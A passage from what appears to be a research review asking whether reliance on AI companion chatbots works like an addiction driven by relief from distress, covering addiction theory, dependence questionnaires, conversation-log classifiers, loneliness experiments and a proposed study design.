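The human evidence also points towards choice. In the beer-and-chocolate test, the keys no longer showed any reward once the mood statements began, so people had to rely on what they knew each key would earn. In another of Hogarth's experiments, smokers first smoked as much as they wanted. Those put in a good mood then chose tobacco less often, as one would expect, but those whose mood had worsened chose it more. Hogarth also counted 11 tests of whether drug users act out of habit, meaning that they carry on even when the drug has lost its value. Eight of the tests went against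 the habit theory.

His account also has a gap, because several experiments, including his own, found that more dependent people do not respond more strongly to low mood than less dependent people do. He concludes that dependent people value the drug highly in general, and that responding to distress is an additional risk for those who use it to cope. That seems a fair reading, but it gives relief a smaller role in addiction than Koob does.

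Robinson and Berridge would add that a deliberate choice can still be compulsive. A starving person chooses to eat, and may resist for a while, but hunger has distorted the choice. Hogarth's account is more hopeful for Joan. If she opens the app because she expects it to help more than anything else would, something that reliably helped more should draw her away. His review reports that people choose a drug less often when they have better alternatives.

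### Gambling, gaming and social media

In 2016, Matthias Brand and colleagues proposed I-PACE (Interaction of Person-Affect-Cognition-Execution), the best-known model of addictive behaviour online, and they revised it in 2019. In this model, vulnerabilities such as depression or impulsiveness shape how people react to bad moods and to reminders of the activity, what they expect it to do for them, and how well they can hold back. At first the activity mostly brings gratification. As control weakens, gratification fades and compensation grows, meaning that people increasingly play or scroll to escape bad feelings or to make up for something missing elsewhere.

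A change from playing for fun to playing to escape is close to Koob's shift from positive to negative reinforcement, without the drug. But most of the evidence compares people with and without problems at one point in time. Even if heavy gamers play to escape now, these comparisons can't show whether they used to play for fun or were escaping from the beginning.

Surveys repeatedly find that people who gamble or play games to escape report more harm than those who do it for fun. Some of this association is circular, because DSM-5 lists gambling when distressed as a symptom of gambling disorder, and its proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder include playing to relieve a bad mood. Gambling can also worsen the distress that prompts it, since someone who bets to forget their debts will usually end up with larger ones. Gaming can do something similar through lost sleep or missed work,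 but less directly.

Incentive sensitisation may apply here as well. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of Parkinson's patients on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop strong new urges, which can become compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. These patients didn't need a history of relief to develop the urges. Uncertainty also seems to increase wanting, since rats find a cue that is followed by food half the time more attractive than one that is always followed by food. The unpredictable payouts of a slot machine could increase wanting in the same way, even in people who were content before they played.

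The best test of withdrawal is to ask people to stop. For gambling, the evidence comes mainly from gamblers' memories. Many recall being restless and irritable after quitting, but they had often just lost a lot of money, which could also explain those feelings. For gaming, Dean Kaptsis and colleagues reviewed 34 studies in 2016 and found the evidence on withdrawal very underdeveloped, most of it from fixed survey questions. Daniel King and colleagues then asked 24 gamers, nine of whom screened positive for gaming disorder, to stop for 84 hours. All 24 managed it, and the group was playing less afterwards. A group of 24 heavy smokers probably would not all manage the same, although these gamers were volunteers who knew the break would be short.

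In a 2018 study by Stefan Stieger and David Lewetz, 152 people gave up social media for a week and reported their feelings three times a day. Craving and boredom rose slightly, and 59% of participants slipped at least once, but negative affect didn't rise and use didn't surge when the week ended. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. On average, the users became slightly happier and used Facebook less once they could return, the opposite of what withdrawal should produce. However, most participants in both studies were ordinary users, and a few people could have suffered badly without changing the averages much.

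### Which links hold?

| Link | Drugs | Gambling, gaming and social media |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Shown in laboratories, mainly for people who use drugs to cope; weak or absent in most daily-life studies | Commonly reported; the order of events is rarely tested |
| Relief | Firm for withdrawal; mixed for ordinary distress | Commonly reported; little experimental evidence |
| Learning | Firm in animals; indirect in people | Largely untested |
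| Escalation | Firm that use can escalate; disputed whether distress drives it | Plausible for gambling; unclear for the others |
| Withdrawal | Firm for nicotine, alcohol and opiates; disputed as the main cause of relapse | Some craving and boredom; little sign of lasting distress |

For drugs, the strongest evidence is for withdrawal and its relief, which depend most directly on the drug's effects on the body. For behaviours such as gambling and gaming, none of the five links is firmly established. The best-supported finding is that people who gamble or play games to escape tend to have more problems, but this could be true without a relief loop, for instance if depression causes both the desire to escape and the problems. If losing an AI companion caused clear withdrawal, companions would be more like nicotine than gaming and social media have so far appeared to be.

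## How is dependence on AI companions measured?

Most researchers measure dependence on AI companions with questionnaires. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT". Their total scores can rank them by how attached they are to a chatbot, or by how much they think they would miss it. But the relief loop is a sequence of events, and a questionnaire filled in once can't show whether distress came before use or whether relief brought people back.

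### The main scales

Several of the scales are adapted from questionnaires about other addictions. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which its developers tested on 1,040 adults in Taiwan, follows the proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the six-item PUCAI-6 (Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence) is adapted from a questionnaire about social media addiction. Both scales cover preoccupation, tolerance, withdrawal and using the chatbot to change one's mood.

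Chen, Wang and colleagues built their scale, the CAIDS, from older questionnaires and interviews with 31 Chinese students who rated themselves as highly dependent. It gives separate scores for loss of control, withdrawal, improved mood and harm. In a survey of 892 students, those who scored higher on withdrawal or harm reported lower wellbeing, but the team found no such link for improved mood, a difference that a single total would not have shown.

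The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight items, several of them about needing a chatbot for information or work. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026) gave a Spanish translation to 200 students in Paraguay. Scores barely correlated with anxiety (0.07) or depression (0.10). This is weak evidence against relief-driven dependence, because most of the students wanted help with their studies and only ten used chatbots mainly for emotional support.

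Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) avoided addiction criteria in *LLM-D12* because people can rely on a chatbot without anything being wrong. They tested 26 statements on 526 British users and kept 12. Six measure instrumental dependency, such as needing the chatbot for decisions, and six measure relationship dependency, such as treating it as a companion. This separates Joan from a manager who consults ChatGPT about everything at work. However, the items about feeling uneasy without the chatbot all concern decisions, and none of the relationship items are about losing access, so the scale can't detect withdrawal from a companion.

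The Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) is probably the scale closest to companion users' experience. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) based it on interviews with 52 people who had emotional relationships with chatbots, then tested it on 673 Chinese users. Scores correlated more strongly with the share of a person's conversations that were emotional (0.44) than with daily time spent (0.27), so hours of use are a poor measure of attachment. The HAABI is meant as a neutral measure of a bond. It has no items on harm or loss of control, and a high scorer may be content.

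The AIED, a five-item scale of emotional dependence, has the largest sample. *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* (Wei, Chueng and Liu, 2026) reports testing it on 5,855 people. The scale is designed to exclude task use and time spent, which is a sensible aim, but the published summary is a short conference abstract that omits the items' wording and the range of scores, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the scale measures relief.

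The table compares the scales. A factor is a group of items that people tend to answer in similar ways.

| Scale | Items and possible total | Tested on | Structure | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 items, 11–44 | 1,040 adults in Taiwan | One total score | Attachment to the chatbot |
| PUCAI-6 | 6 items, 6–30 | Users in China | One total score | Attachment to the chatbot |
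| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale (Spanish) | 8 items, 8–56 | 200 students in Paraguay | One factor | Emotional relief |
| LLM-D12 | 12 items, 6–36 for each half | 526 adults in the UK | Two factors | Distress at losing a companion |
| AIED | 5 items | 5,855 people | One factor | Task use, by design |
| HAABI | 20 items, 20–100 | 673 users in China | Four factors | Harm and loss of control |
| CAIDS | 20 items, 20–120 | 547 and 687 students in China | Four factors | Attachment to the chatbot |

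Vasiliu gives the top score on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale as 55, but this must be an error, since 11 items scored from 1 to 4 add up to at most 44.

### How the items match the five links

Some items come close to individual links in the relief loop, but none tests one properly.

| Link | A close item | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sharing feelings with the AI when distressed (HAABI) | Doesn't compare bad moments with good ones |
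| Relief | Feeling less alone when needing to talk (LLM-D12) | Records a belief about the chatbot's effect, not a change in feeling |
| Learning | None | No item connects the relief from one session with the next session |
| Escalation | Spending more and more time with chatbots (AI Chatbot Dependence Scale) | Doesn't show whether relief has shrunk or interest has grown |
| Withdrawal | Feeling anxious or uncomfortable without chatbots (AI Chatbot Dependence Scale) | Usually hypothetical, with no comparison to life before the chatbot |

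The HAABI item about distress comes closest to measuring what triggers use. The inventory's four factors explained only about a quarter of the variation in answers to it, less than for any other item. Turning to a chatbot when upset may therefore be partly separate from feeling bonded to it. If so, a bonding score will miss some people who use a companion for relief but feel little affection for it.

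Another weakness of answers about withdrawal is that most people who agree they would feel anxious without a chatbot have never had to go without it for long. They are predicting how they would feel, and people tend to overestimate how bad a loss will feel. Even an accurate prediction would not show whether the feeling was withdrawal, grief or the return of an old loneliness.

Developers usually report that their scales are internally consistent, meaning that people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. The relationship half of the LLM-D12 scores 0.91 out of 1 on this measure. Consistency is useful for ranking people, but it isn't evidence of a relief-driven loop. The answers would be just as consistent if some people loved their chatbots and agreed with every item.

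### The circularity problem

If researchers take the criteria for an addiction, change the name of the activity and give the resulting questionnaire to enough people, some will score highly. The researchers may then seem to have discovered a new addiction, although they assumed that the activity resembled one when they wrote the questionnaire. Vasiliu calls this risk a "conceptual tautology".

Liam Satchell and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2020 by rewording items from social media addiction scales to be about spending time with friends in person. The questionnaire performed well on the usual statistical checks. The team classified 69% of participants as addicted to their friends, using the same sort of scoring rule as the social media studies.

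Pete could have similar trouble with the PUCAI-6. When his detective story is at its best, he thinks about it at work, plays for longer each night, finds it hard to stop, gets annoyed when the servers are down and goes to bed too late. He would score highly on five of the scale's six topics even though he has never opened the app to relieve distress. The sixth topic is using the chatbot to change one's mood, and he might agree with that too, because a good murder story cheers him up.

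In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies and compared what each team intended to study with what its questions measured. Of the six teams that set out to study emotional dependence, four used items about addiction or compulsive use, and only one clearly measured emotional dependence. Another team, studying addiction to social chatbots, borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

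Dagnino and colleagues also found scales that combined different things into a single score. One included difficulty stopping, the statement that ChatGPT is "like an intimate friend", and a preference for using it to look things up, so a lonely person and a busy student could get the same total for unrelated reasons. Researchers also reused scales for purposes that the developers hadn't tested, so two studies of "AI dependence" may not measure the same thing. Dagnino and colleagues conclude that most scales are based on the assumption that problematic AI use is structured like gambling or gaming problems, which research ought to test.

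They don't want to discard the addiction criteria, since several of the studies found signs of tolerance, withdrawal and compulsive use. They propose treating use as problematic only if it causes real impairment, loss of control or distress, and keeping a category for reliance that helps people. This would stop researchers from counting every enthusiast as an addict. It wouldn't show whether relief causes the problematic use, because someone could lose control through incentive sensitisation without being distressed to begin with.

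Circularity also affects research on causes. In the year-long study by Suh and colleagues, using AI to relieve bad feelings counted towards the score for problematic use. A simple remedy is to leave such items out of the score and check whether the relationship still holds.

### Reading dependence from conversations

Conversation logs avoid some problems of self-report because they record what people wrote at the time. In 2025, Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran 25 automatic classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations, alongside their randomised trial of chatbot use. Each classifier was a language model instructed to look for one thing, such as loneliness or signs of dependence. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signs. To protect privacy, nobody read these conversations, so the researchers couldn't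 check how often the classifiers had mislabelled them.

Later that year, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company warned that small changes in method can greatly change estimates of something this rare.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 114 transcripts, donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, for 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance. Three to five people read and labelled each transcript, and their agreement was fairly good, with a median of 0.73 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63% of transcripts, but in only 9.8% of users' messages.

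The 63% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because more than 60% of the instances were people sharing details of their private lives or treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which is roughly what a companion app is for. These two behaviours and two of the others have the same names as items in the LLM-D12, so some of the questionnaires' difficulties probably apply here too. The study also found harm in 12 transcripts, and harm tended to appear alongside emotional dependence. This isn't surprising, because "dependency" was itself counted as a harm.

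Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether openly available language models could detect the same behaviours. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up reached their target of 0.70. The best set-up for detecting people who let the AI judge their emotional problems for them scored 0.93.

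Such scores would be lower in ordinary use, where the behaviour is much rarer than in the test. It appeared in one in five test messages, but in only 87 of the 12,726 user messages in the full set of transcripts, or about 0.7%. If the detector found 93% of real cases in the test and 93% of its alarms were correct, it must have wrongly flagged about 1.75% of the other messages. In the full transcripts, there are about 145 other messages for every real case, so the detector would raise about 2.5 false alarms per case, and only about one alarm in four would be correct. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because half of the negative examples in the test contained other overreliance behaviours, which are harder to distinguish from the target behaviour than small talk is.

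Compulsive return, the behaviour most relevant to the relief loop, was measured least successfully. It occurred once in the whole collection, readers agreed on it less than on any other overreliance behaviour (0.53), and no model detected it. This may be partly because returning shows mostly in session times, while these detectors analyse text. Among users whose chats had usable dates, the typical history also spanned only a few hours.

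Any detector would also need to recognise fiction. The researchers removed 41 transcripts that consisted entirely of role-play, because what a character feels may have nothing to do with the user. That was reasonable, but it required human judgement. An automatic system might well mistake a character's distress in Pete's detective story for Pete's own.

### Measures that follow the sequence

Experience sampling is the obvious way to establish the order of events, and Chen, Xue and colleagues call for it in future work on bonding. For a companion, the most useful times to ask about mood are just before a session, just after it and perhaps an hour later, to see whether the relief lasts. Researchers also need ratings at random times when the person isn't using the app. Without these, they might find that Joan was upset before most of her sessions but miss that she was equally upset at other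 times.

Usage logs can supply the exact times and lengths of sessions, which is much better than asking people to estimate them. In 2021, Doug Parry and colleagues combined studies of digital media and found a correlation of only about 0.38 between self-reported and device-recorded use. But logs alone can't distinguish Joan from Pete, and a log from one app won't include the sessions of someone who moves to another chatbot for the night.

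Motive questionnaires record people's reasons for using AI, which usage logs don't. Huang and colleagues studied Chinese adolescents with a 12-item questionnaire covering four motives: escape, social contact, entertainment and getting things done. This is a quick way to find people who think they use AI for relief, but people's general reasons may not match what they do on a particular day. Dora and colleagues found that drinkers who say they drink to cope aren't especially likely to drink on bad days, and the same could be true of people who say they chat with AI to cope.

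Craving ratings are more immediate. It is better to ask separately how much someone wants to feel less bad and how much they expect to enjoy the conversation, because a single question about wanting to open the app would mix the two. In the smoking experiment by Leventhal and colleagues, for example, bad moods predicted the urge to smoke for relief but not the urge to smoke for enjoyment.

Researchers can also measure how much money someone would need to give up their companion for a day. The person names the lowest payment they would accept, and a computer then draws a random offer. If the offer is at least that high, they receive the offered amount and lose access for the day. Otherwise they keep the app and receive no money. This encourages honest answers because people who overstate their price may miss an offer they would have gladly taken, and people who understate it may lose the app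 for too little. Hunt Allcott and colleagues used this kind of method in their Facebook study.

A high price isn't by itself a sign of addiction, because people rightly place a high value on things that are good for them. A price that changes with mood would be stronger evidence. If Joan wants £5 on a good evening and £40 after an argument, relief is probably a large part of what she values.

### A minimal protocol

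A study could separate relief from pleasure by combining a few of these measures over four weeks. If possible, it should recruit new users, before escape turns into avoidance. Participants would install a program that records when they open any companion app and sends six short surveys a day at random times. In each survey, they would rate four things from 0 to 10: their current distress, their boredom, how much they want the companion in order to feel better, and how much they expect to enjoy it. Boredom is mildly unpleasant, so without its own rating it would make Pete look like Joan.

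The program would also have to make the person wait 15 minutes at one in four openings of the app, chosen at random. Every time, with or without a wait, they would rate their distress when they tried to open the app and again 15 minutes later. Because the waits are assigned at random, the openings with and without a wait should be alike on average. If distress falls by 3 points while people chat and by 2 while they wait, the companion accounts for about 1 point of relief and the passage of time for the rest.

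After the wait, the person could open the app or leave it closed. This comes close to testing what would have kept Joan and Pete from using it. If Joan's distress has passed by itself, she should often leave the app closed, whereas Pete will still want to find out who poisoned the vicar in his story. The wait might also reveal avoidance. Someone who calmly opens the app at nine every evening, but becomes lonelier during the waits, may have been using it to prevent loneliness.

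| Measure | Mostly relief | Mostly pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| When the person opens the app | More often when distress is above their own average | When they expect to enjoy it, whatever their distress |
| Change over 15 minutes | Distress falls more when chatting than when waiting | Little distress to relieve |
| If distress passes during the wait | Often leaves the app closed | Usually opens it anyway |
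| Price of a day without it | Higher on bad days | Higher when the conversation or story is good |

To test the trigger and learning links together, researchers could estimate how likely each person is to open the app in the hour after a random survey:

log-odds of opening = a + bD + cE + dR + e(D × R)

Log-odds are a standard way to express a probability so that effects can be added. D is the person's distress compared with their own average, E is how much they expect to enjoy the companion, and R is how much relief they got the last time they used it while upset. The starting level, a, differs from person to person. If b is above zero, distress makes use more likely even when expected enjoyment is the same, which supports the trigger link. If e is above zero, distress raises the likelihood of use more after a session that soothed the person, as the learning link predicts. For someone like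 Pete, b and e should be near zero and c should be large.

R is the weakest part of this design because nobody assigns it at random. A session may have soothed Joan because her problem that night was minor, and she may also prefer to chat about minor problems. A positive e would therefore be evidence of learning, but not proof.

Six surveys a day for 28 days makes 168 per person. Someone who is unusually distressed at one survey in ten would report this only about 17 times, too few to classify an individual with much confidence. But 200 participants would give more than 2,000 such reports even if they missed a third of the surveys, which should be enough to detect a moderate effect across the group. Testing escalation and withdrawal would take longer and require ratings from before people first used a companion.

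The wait could create some of the distress it is meant to measure, since most people are irritated when an app won't open. Applying the same wait to another app that participants use often, such as a video app, would show how much of the reaction is ordinary impatience. Participants also need to be able to skip the wait with one tap, because some will open the companion in a crisis. The program should record those skips, which ought to cluster on bad evenings if people use the companion for relief.

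## Do people turn to AI companions when distressed, and do they feel better afterwards?

People who are anxious or depressed seem somewhat more likely to become dependent on AI, and a short conversation with a companion makes people slightly less lonely on average. Researchers know much less about whether this relief reinforces use. No study seems to have tested whether people who get more relief from a companion return to it sooner when they are next upset.

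### Distress first, dependence later

In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, with an average age of 13, in spring 2022 and again that autumn to see whether distress or dependence comes first. They used a cross-lagged model, which estimates whether one measure in spring predicts another in autumn after accounting for the starting level of each. Adolescents who were one standard deviation more depressed in spring scored about 0.10 standard deviations higher on AI dependence in autumn. For anxiety, the figure was 0.08. The estimates for dependence predicting later depression and anxiety were both 0.02 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

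Motives also fitted the relief account. Adolescents who were more depressed were more likely to use AI in autumn to escape their problems or to avoid being alone, and those who had these motives in spring were more dependent by autumn. Using AI for entertainment or information didn't predict later dependence. This suggests that Joan is at more risk than Pete. But escape accounted for only 0.008 of the 0.10 link between depression and dependence, and social motives for 0.005, so these motives leave most of the link unexplained. The findings on entertainment and information also conflict with the year-long study by Suh and colleagues, in which all four motives predicted later problems.

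This study may be weak evidence about AI companions. Huang and colleagues defined AI broadly enough to include Siri and service robots, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so most of these adolescents were probably thinking of voice assistants. The team also set a low threshold for dependence, an average answer above 2 on a four-point scale, which 17% of the adolescents met in spring and 24% in autumn. An adolescent could meet it by mildly disagreeing with four of the five statements and mildly agreeing with one. Average anxiety and depression fell slightly between the two surveys, so rising distress can't explain why dependence became more common.

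Loneliness also predicted later chatbot use in a year-long study that PsyPost describes. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, cites research on Chinese college students in which depression was associated with using AI for companionship but not for learning. However, unhappy people may also become dependent because they enjoy the conversations. *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 563 chatbot users, found that flow, or enjoyable absorption in the conversation, partly explained the link between low self-esteem and problematic use, as did escapism and social anxiety. It surveyed each person only once, so it couldn't establish what came first.

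### What users say they want

Few of the 404 companion users in the MIT survey said they started because they were lonely. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), the full account of the survey, reports that companionship made up 12% of reasons for starting and 10% of reasons for continuing, while curiosity about the technology fell from 31% to 21%. These percentages appear to be shares of all the reasons given, so if people could pick several, more than 12% of users may have started for companionship.

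Lonelier people also used their companions only slightly more than others did. Loneliness correlated at 0.05 with how often people used them and at 0.10 with how long they stayed. This is only weak evidence against the trigger link, because a companion that relieved loneliness would shrink these correlations.

Liu and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to sort the users into seven profiles.

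| Profile | Share | Loneliness | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | Low | Started from curiosity, stayed for emotional support |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | Below average | Long sessions and high problematic use, with adequate social lives |
| Lonely light users | 15% | High | Emotional support and companionship |
| Lonely moderate users | 14% | High | Emotional support and companionship, with high problematic use |
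| AI-wary light users | 12% | Low | Practical help and recreation |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | High | Companionship, in short sessions |
| Disengaged light users | 8% | Average | Started from curiosity, stayed for practical help |

People in the three lonely profiles make up 39% of the sample, and in all three they tended to want company or emotional support. If the relief loop exists, it is probably most common among these people. But the fulfilled dependent users, who weren't lonely, scored about as high on problematic use as the lonely moderate users, so loneliness can't be the only route to heavy reliance. The profiles also overlap a lot. The silhouette score, which measures how well people fit their own group on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.04, so the average user was about as close to another profile as to their own.

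People may also use companions for support without thinking of that as their motive. In a Stanford University study reported by PhillyVoice, just under 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason, yet users sought emotional and social support in more than 80% of the transcripts reviewed. Many may start using companions out of curiosity and continue because of the support.

Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of role-play companions in Australia for *Beyond Her*. Some said that distress prompted them to use the companions. One went to a character "whenever I feel like my emotions are breaking". Others chose a character to suit their mood. These accounts don't show how often the same people open the app when they feel fine.

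### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

The evidence for relief is better, because researchers can randomly assign people to use a companion. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people recruited online to rate their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after spending 15 minutes in one of five ways.

| How they spent 15 minutes | People | Before | After | Change |
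|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the comparison. The chatbot group did about 12 points better than people who sat alone with their thoughts, about 4 points better than people who used YouTube, and no better than people who talked to a stranger from the same recruitment site. YouTube is probably the most realistic comparison for Joan, since she is unlikely to spend a bad evening without her phone.

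De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than YouTube did, but they mainly tested whether loneliness fell within each group. The fall was statistically significant for the chatbot and narrowly missed significance for YouTube, which doesn't show that the chatbot worked better. With so few people in each group, a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

A larger experiment with 1,381 people gives firmer evidence that the chatbot's style matters. Everyone talked to GPT-4, but the model was given different instructions for different people. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant that avoided personal talk. Loneliness rose by half a point with a chatbot that would only do simple arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the assistant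 and 12 with the limited chatbot. In the statistical model, feeling heard accounted for about 6 of the 6.6 points separating the companion from the assistant.

That model can't prove that feeling heard was the cause, because people rated it after the conversation, at about the same time as their loneliness. Someone who enjoyed the chat might have rated both favourably. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago quoted by Fortune (2026), doubts that chatbots give people the sense of being known that they get from another person. He may well be right about lasting connection, but the relief loop doesn't depend on it, because feeling better for an hour could be enough to bring Joan back.

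### A week of conversations

De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported their loneliness. Among the 314 people who completed the week with the companion, loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points per session, from 36.6 to 30.7. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly steady from then on, so there was no clear sign of tolerance after the first day.

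But the relief didn't build up. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day with the companion and 1.4 without it. A later version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes the reductions as "momentary". The relief loop requires a companion that soothes people each evening without making the next evening any better, though many harmless comforts work the same way. A week is also too short to show much about tolerance, and Vasiliu cites a longer trial in which the early benefits of voice chatbots tended to fade.

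A separate group, asked to imagine the same week, slightly underestimated the benefit, predicting an average drop of 4.4 points per session. In the earlier 15-minute experiment, people also expected less benefit from the chatbot than they got, but those assigned to YouTube underestimated its benefit by nearly as much. This may reflect a general tendency to underrate easy ways of feeling better more than a misjudgment specific to AI.

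### Mood among experienced users

In a two-week study closer to ordinary companion use, Deng and colleagues followed 102 people who had used role-play companions before. The team built a platform with 500 characters modelled on popular ones from Character.AI. Participants chatted on it every day for the first week and rated their mood with emojis when they logged in, after five minutes and after ten. They spent the second week without the platform.

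Mood tended to rise within each day's session. The team had sorted people into four groups by their depression, loneliness and social anxiety at the start, and the upward trend was clear in three. It was most consistent among the 10 people with mild distress, and weaker among the 23 with high scores on all three measures than among the 57 healthy people. In the high-scoring group, mood dipped slightly with romantic characters, though the dip wasn't statistically significant at the usual threshold. These results differ from what we might expect if companions mainly relieve distress, which is that the most distressed people would improve most consistently.

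The longer-term results are harder to interpret. Depressive symptoms fell during the week of use in the mildly and highly distressed groups. Deng and colleagues then report a rebound in the mildly distressed group during the week without the platform. They give a p-value of 0.040 for this rise, but their test statistic (Z = 1.05) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, which means the rise could easily be due to chance. The size of the trend they report fits the higher p-value better. Mood declined across the week of use in the 12 people whose main problem was social anxiety. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how any of these people would have felt if they hadn't used the platform.

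### Assigned sessions and chosen ones

The participants in these studies chatted because researchers paid them to, so the results may not apply to people who choose to use a companion app. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 42 people which technologies they used to cope with loneliness, nobody mentioned an AI companion. People who seek one out could get more relief than average because it suits them, or less because their loneliness is harder to reduce.

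Assigned sessions could also understate relief. The average participant began at about 35 to 40 out of 100 for loneliness, so many had little distress to relieve. Joan has more room to improve because she opens the app when she feels bad.

Being in a study could also inflate the benefit. Participants knew the questions were about loneliness, and after 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot they may have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for. To reduce this problem, De Freitas and colleagues ran a final experiment with 713 people in which they asked about loneliness only afterwards. The companion group still scored 11 points lower on loneliness than people who had used the limited chatbot. Some of that gap may reflect the tedium of spending 15 minutes with a chatbot that would discuss only grammar and sums.

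App reviews provide some evidence from people who chose to use a companion. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of 14,440 Replika reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. The Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.7 stars, and the other Replika reviews averaged 4.0. Some users evidently feel relief, but reviews can't show how many, because people who felt nothing may have deleted the app without writing one.

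The team also examined 3,201 conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Conversations in which the user expressed loneliness lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for the rest. Lonely people may talk for longer, but longer conversations also give people more chances to mention loneliness.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a design that could help connect the two kinds of evidence. The researchers asked current users about their own companions, then had some people chat with a generic study chatbot once a week for a month and compared the answers. This comparison can show whether people see an assigned chatbot the same way as one they chose, but not how much relief they get when they choose to open their own. The protocol with random 15-minute waits would measure that relief.

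### Does relief bring people back?

Distress could lead people to use a companion, and using it could relieve them, without the relief having taught them to use it. Joan might open the app on bad evenings because she is alone with her phone then, and she might feel better afterwards, yet she would have opened it just as readily if it had never helped. In that case, negative reinforcement wouldn't explain her habit, and finding her another source of relief might not change it. The heroin experiment showed that distress drives use in rats only after earlier use has brought relief, but nobody seems to have shown this for AI companions.

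The nearest evidence is a three-week trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), in which people either chatted with Replika or played word games every day. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than Replika at a follow-up four weeks later. This is a reason not to assume that companions are inherently addictive. But Replika also had no overall effect on loneliness compared with the games, and if people got little relief, negative reinforcement wouldn't predict a habit.

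The existing daily studies weren't designed to test whether relief brings people back. In the week-long experiment, De Freitas and colleagues paid a $15 bonus to people who completed all seven days and didn't invite back anyone who missed one, so returning depended on money as well as relief. In the study by Deng and colleagues, the 102 participants submitted 2,142 mood ratings, exactly three per person per day for seven days. Because nobody stayed away, the data can't show who would be likely to do so.

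People expected a drop of 4.4 points out of 100 and got 5.9, so they underestimated the benefit by 1.5 points. By a rough estimate using the learning rule in Joan's worked example, which closes 30% of the gap after each session, the first conversation would raise the expected relief by less than half a point. Learning could matter more for people who expect nothing from a chatbot, or who first try one when they are very upset.

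A proper test would follow the same people through repeated episodes of distress. *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness* offers a possible template. It combined phone sensing with repeated loneliness ratings and found that people felt less lonely than usual when they had spent more time than usual interacting with others. Whether the interaction came before the change in loneliness would need separate testing. *Predictors of affect across social contexts* analysed pooled diary data and found that time spent with others face to face didn't predict later loneliness.

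The four-week protocol would follow companion users in this way, but it doesn't control how much relief each session provides. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to a warm or a plainer companion for their first few sessions, with the option to switch in a crisis. The experiment with the caring companion and the formal assistant suggests that relief would differ between the groups by about 6.6 points per session. The learning rule predicts that after three sessions, the relief the two groups expect would differ by about 4.3 points.

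Everyone would then get the same companion, so that only their past experience differed, and researchers would measure how soon they returned to it. Warm conversations are also more enjoyable, so a faster return by the warm group wouldn't be enough to show learning from relief. If people learned from relief, the warm group should return sooner mainly when they are upset, whereas if they learned from pleasure, they should also return sooner on evenings when nothing is wrong.

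## Does regular use leave people lonelier or more distressed?

In the worked example, Joan's habit escalated only if using the app also made her evenings worse or if she lost her other sources of comfort. Four randomised trials and several surveys provide some evidence on whether either happens to real users. Single conversations soothe people, but regular use doesn't seem to make them less lonely over weeks or months, and in the largest trial it made them lonelier. Lost contact with other people is a likelier cause than a rebound after each session, though nobody has tested the two explanations against each other.

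### The French trial

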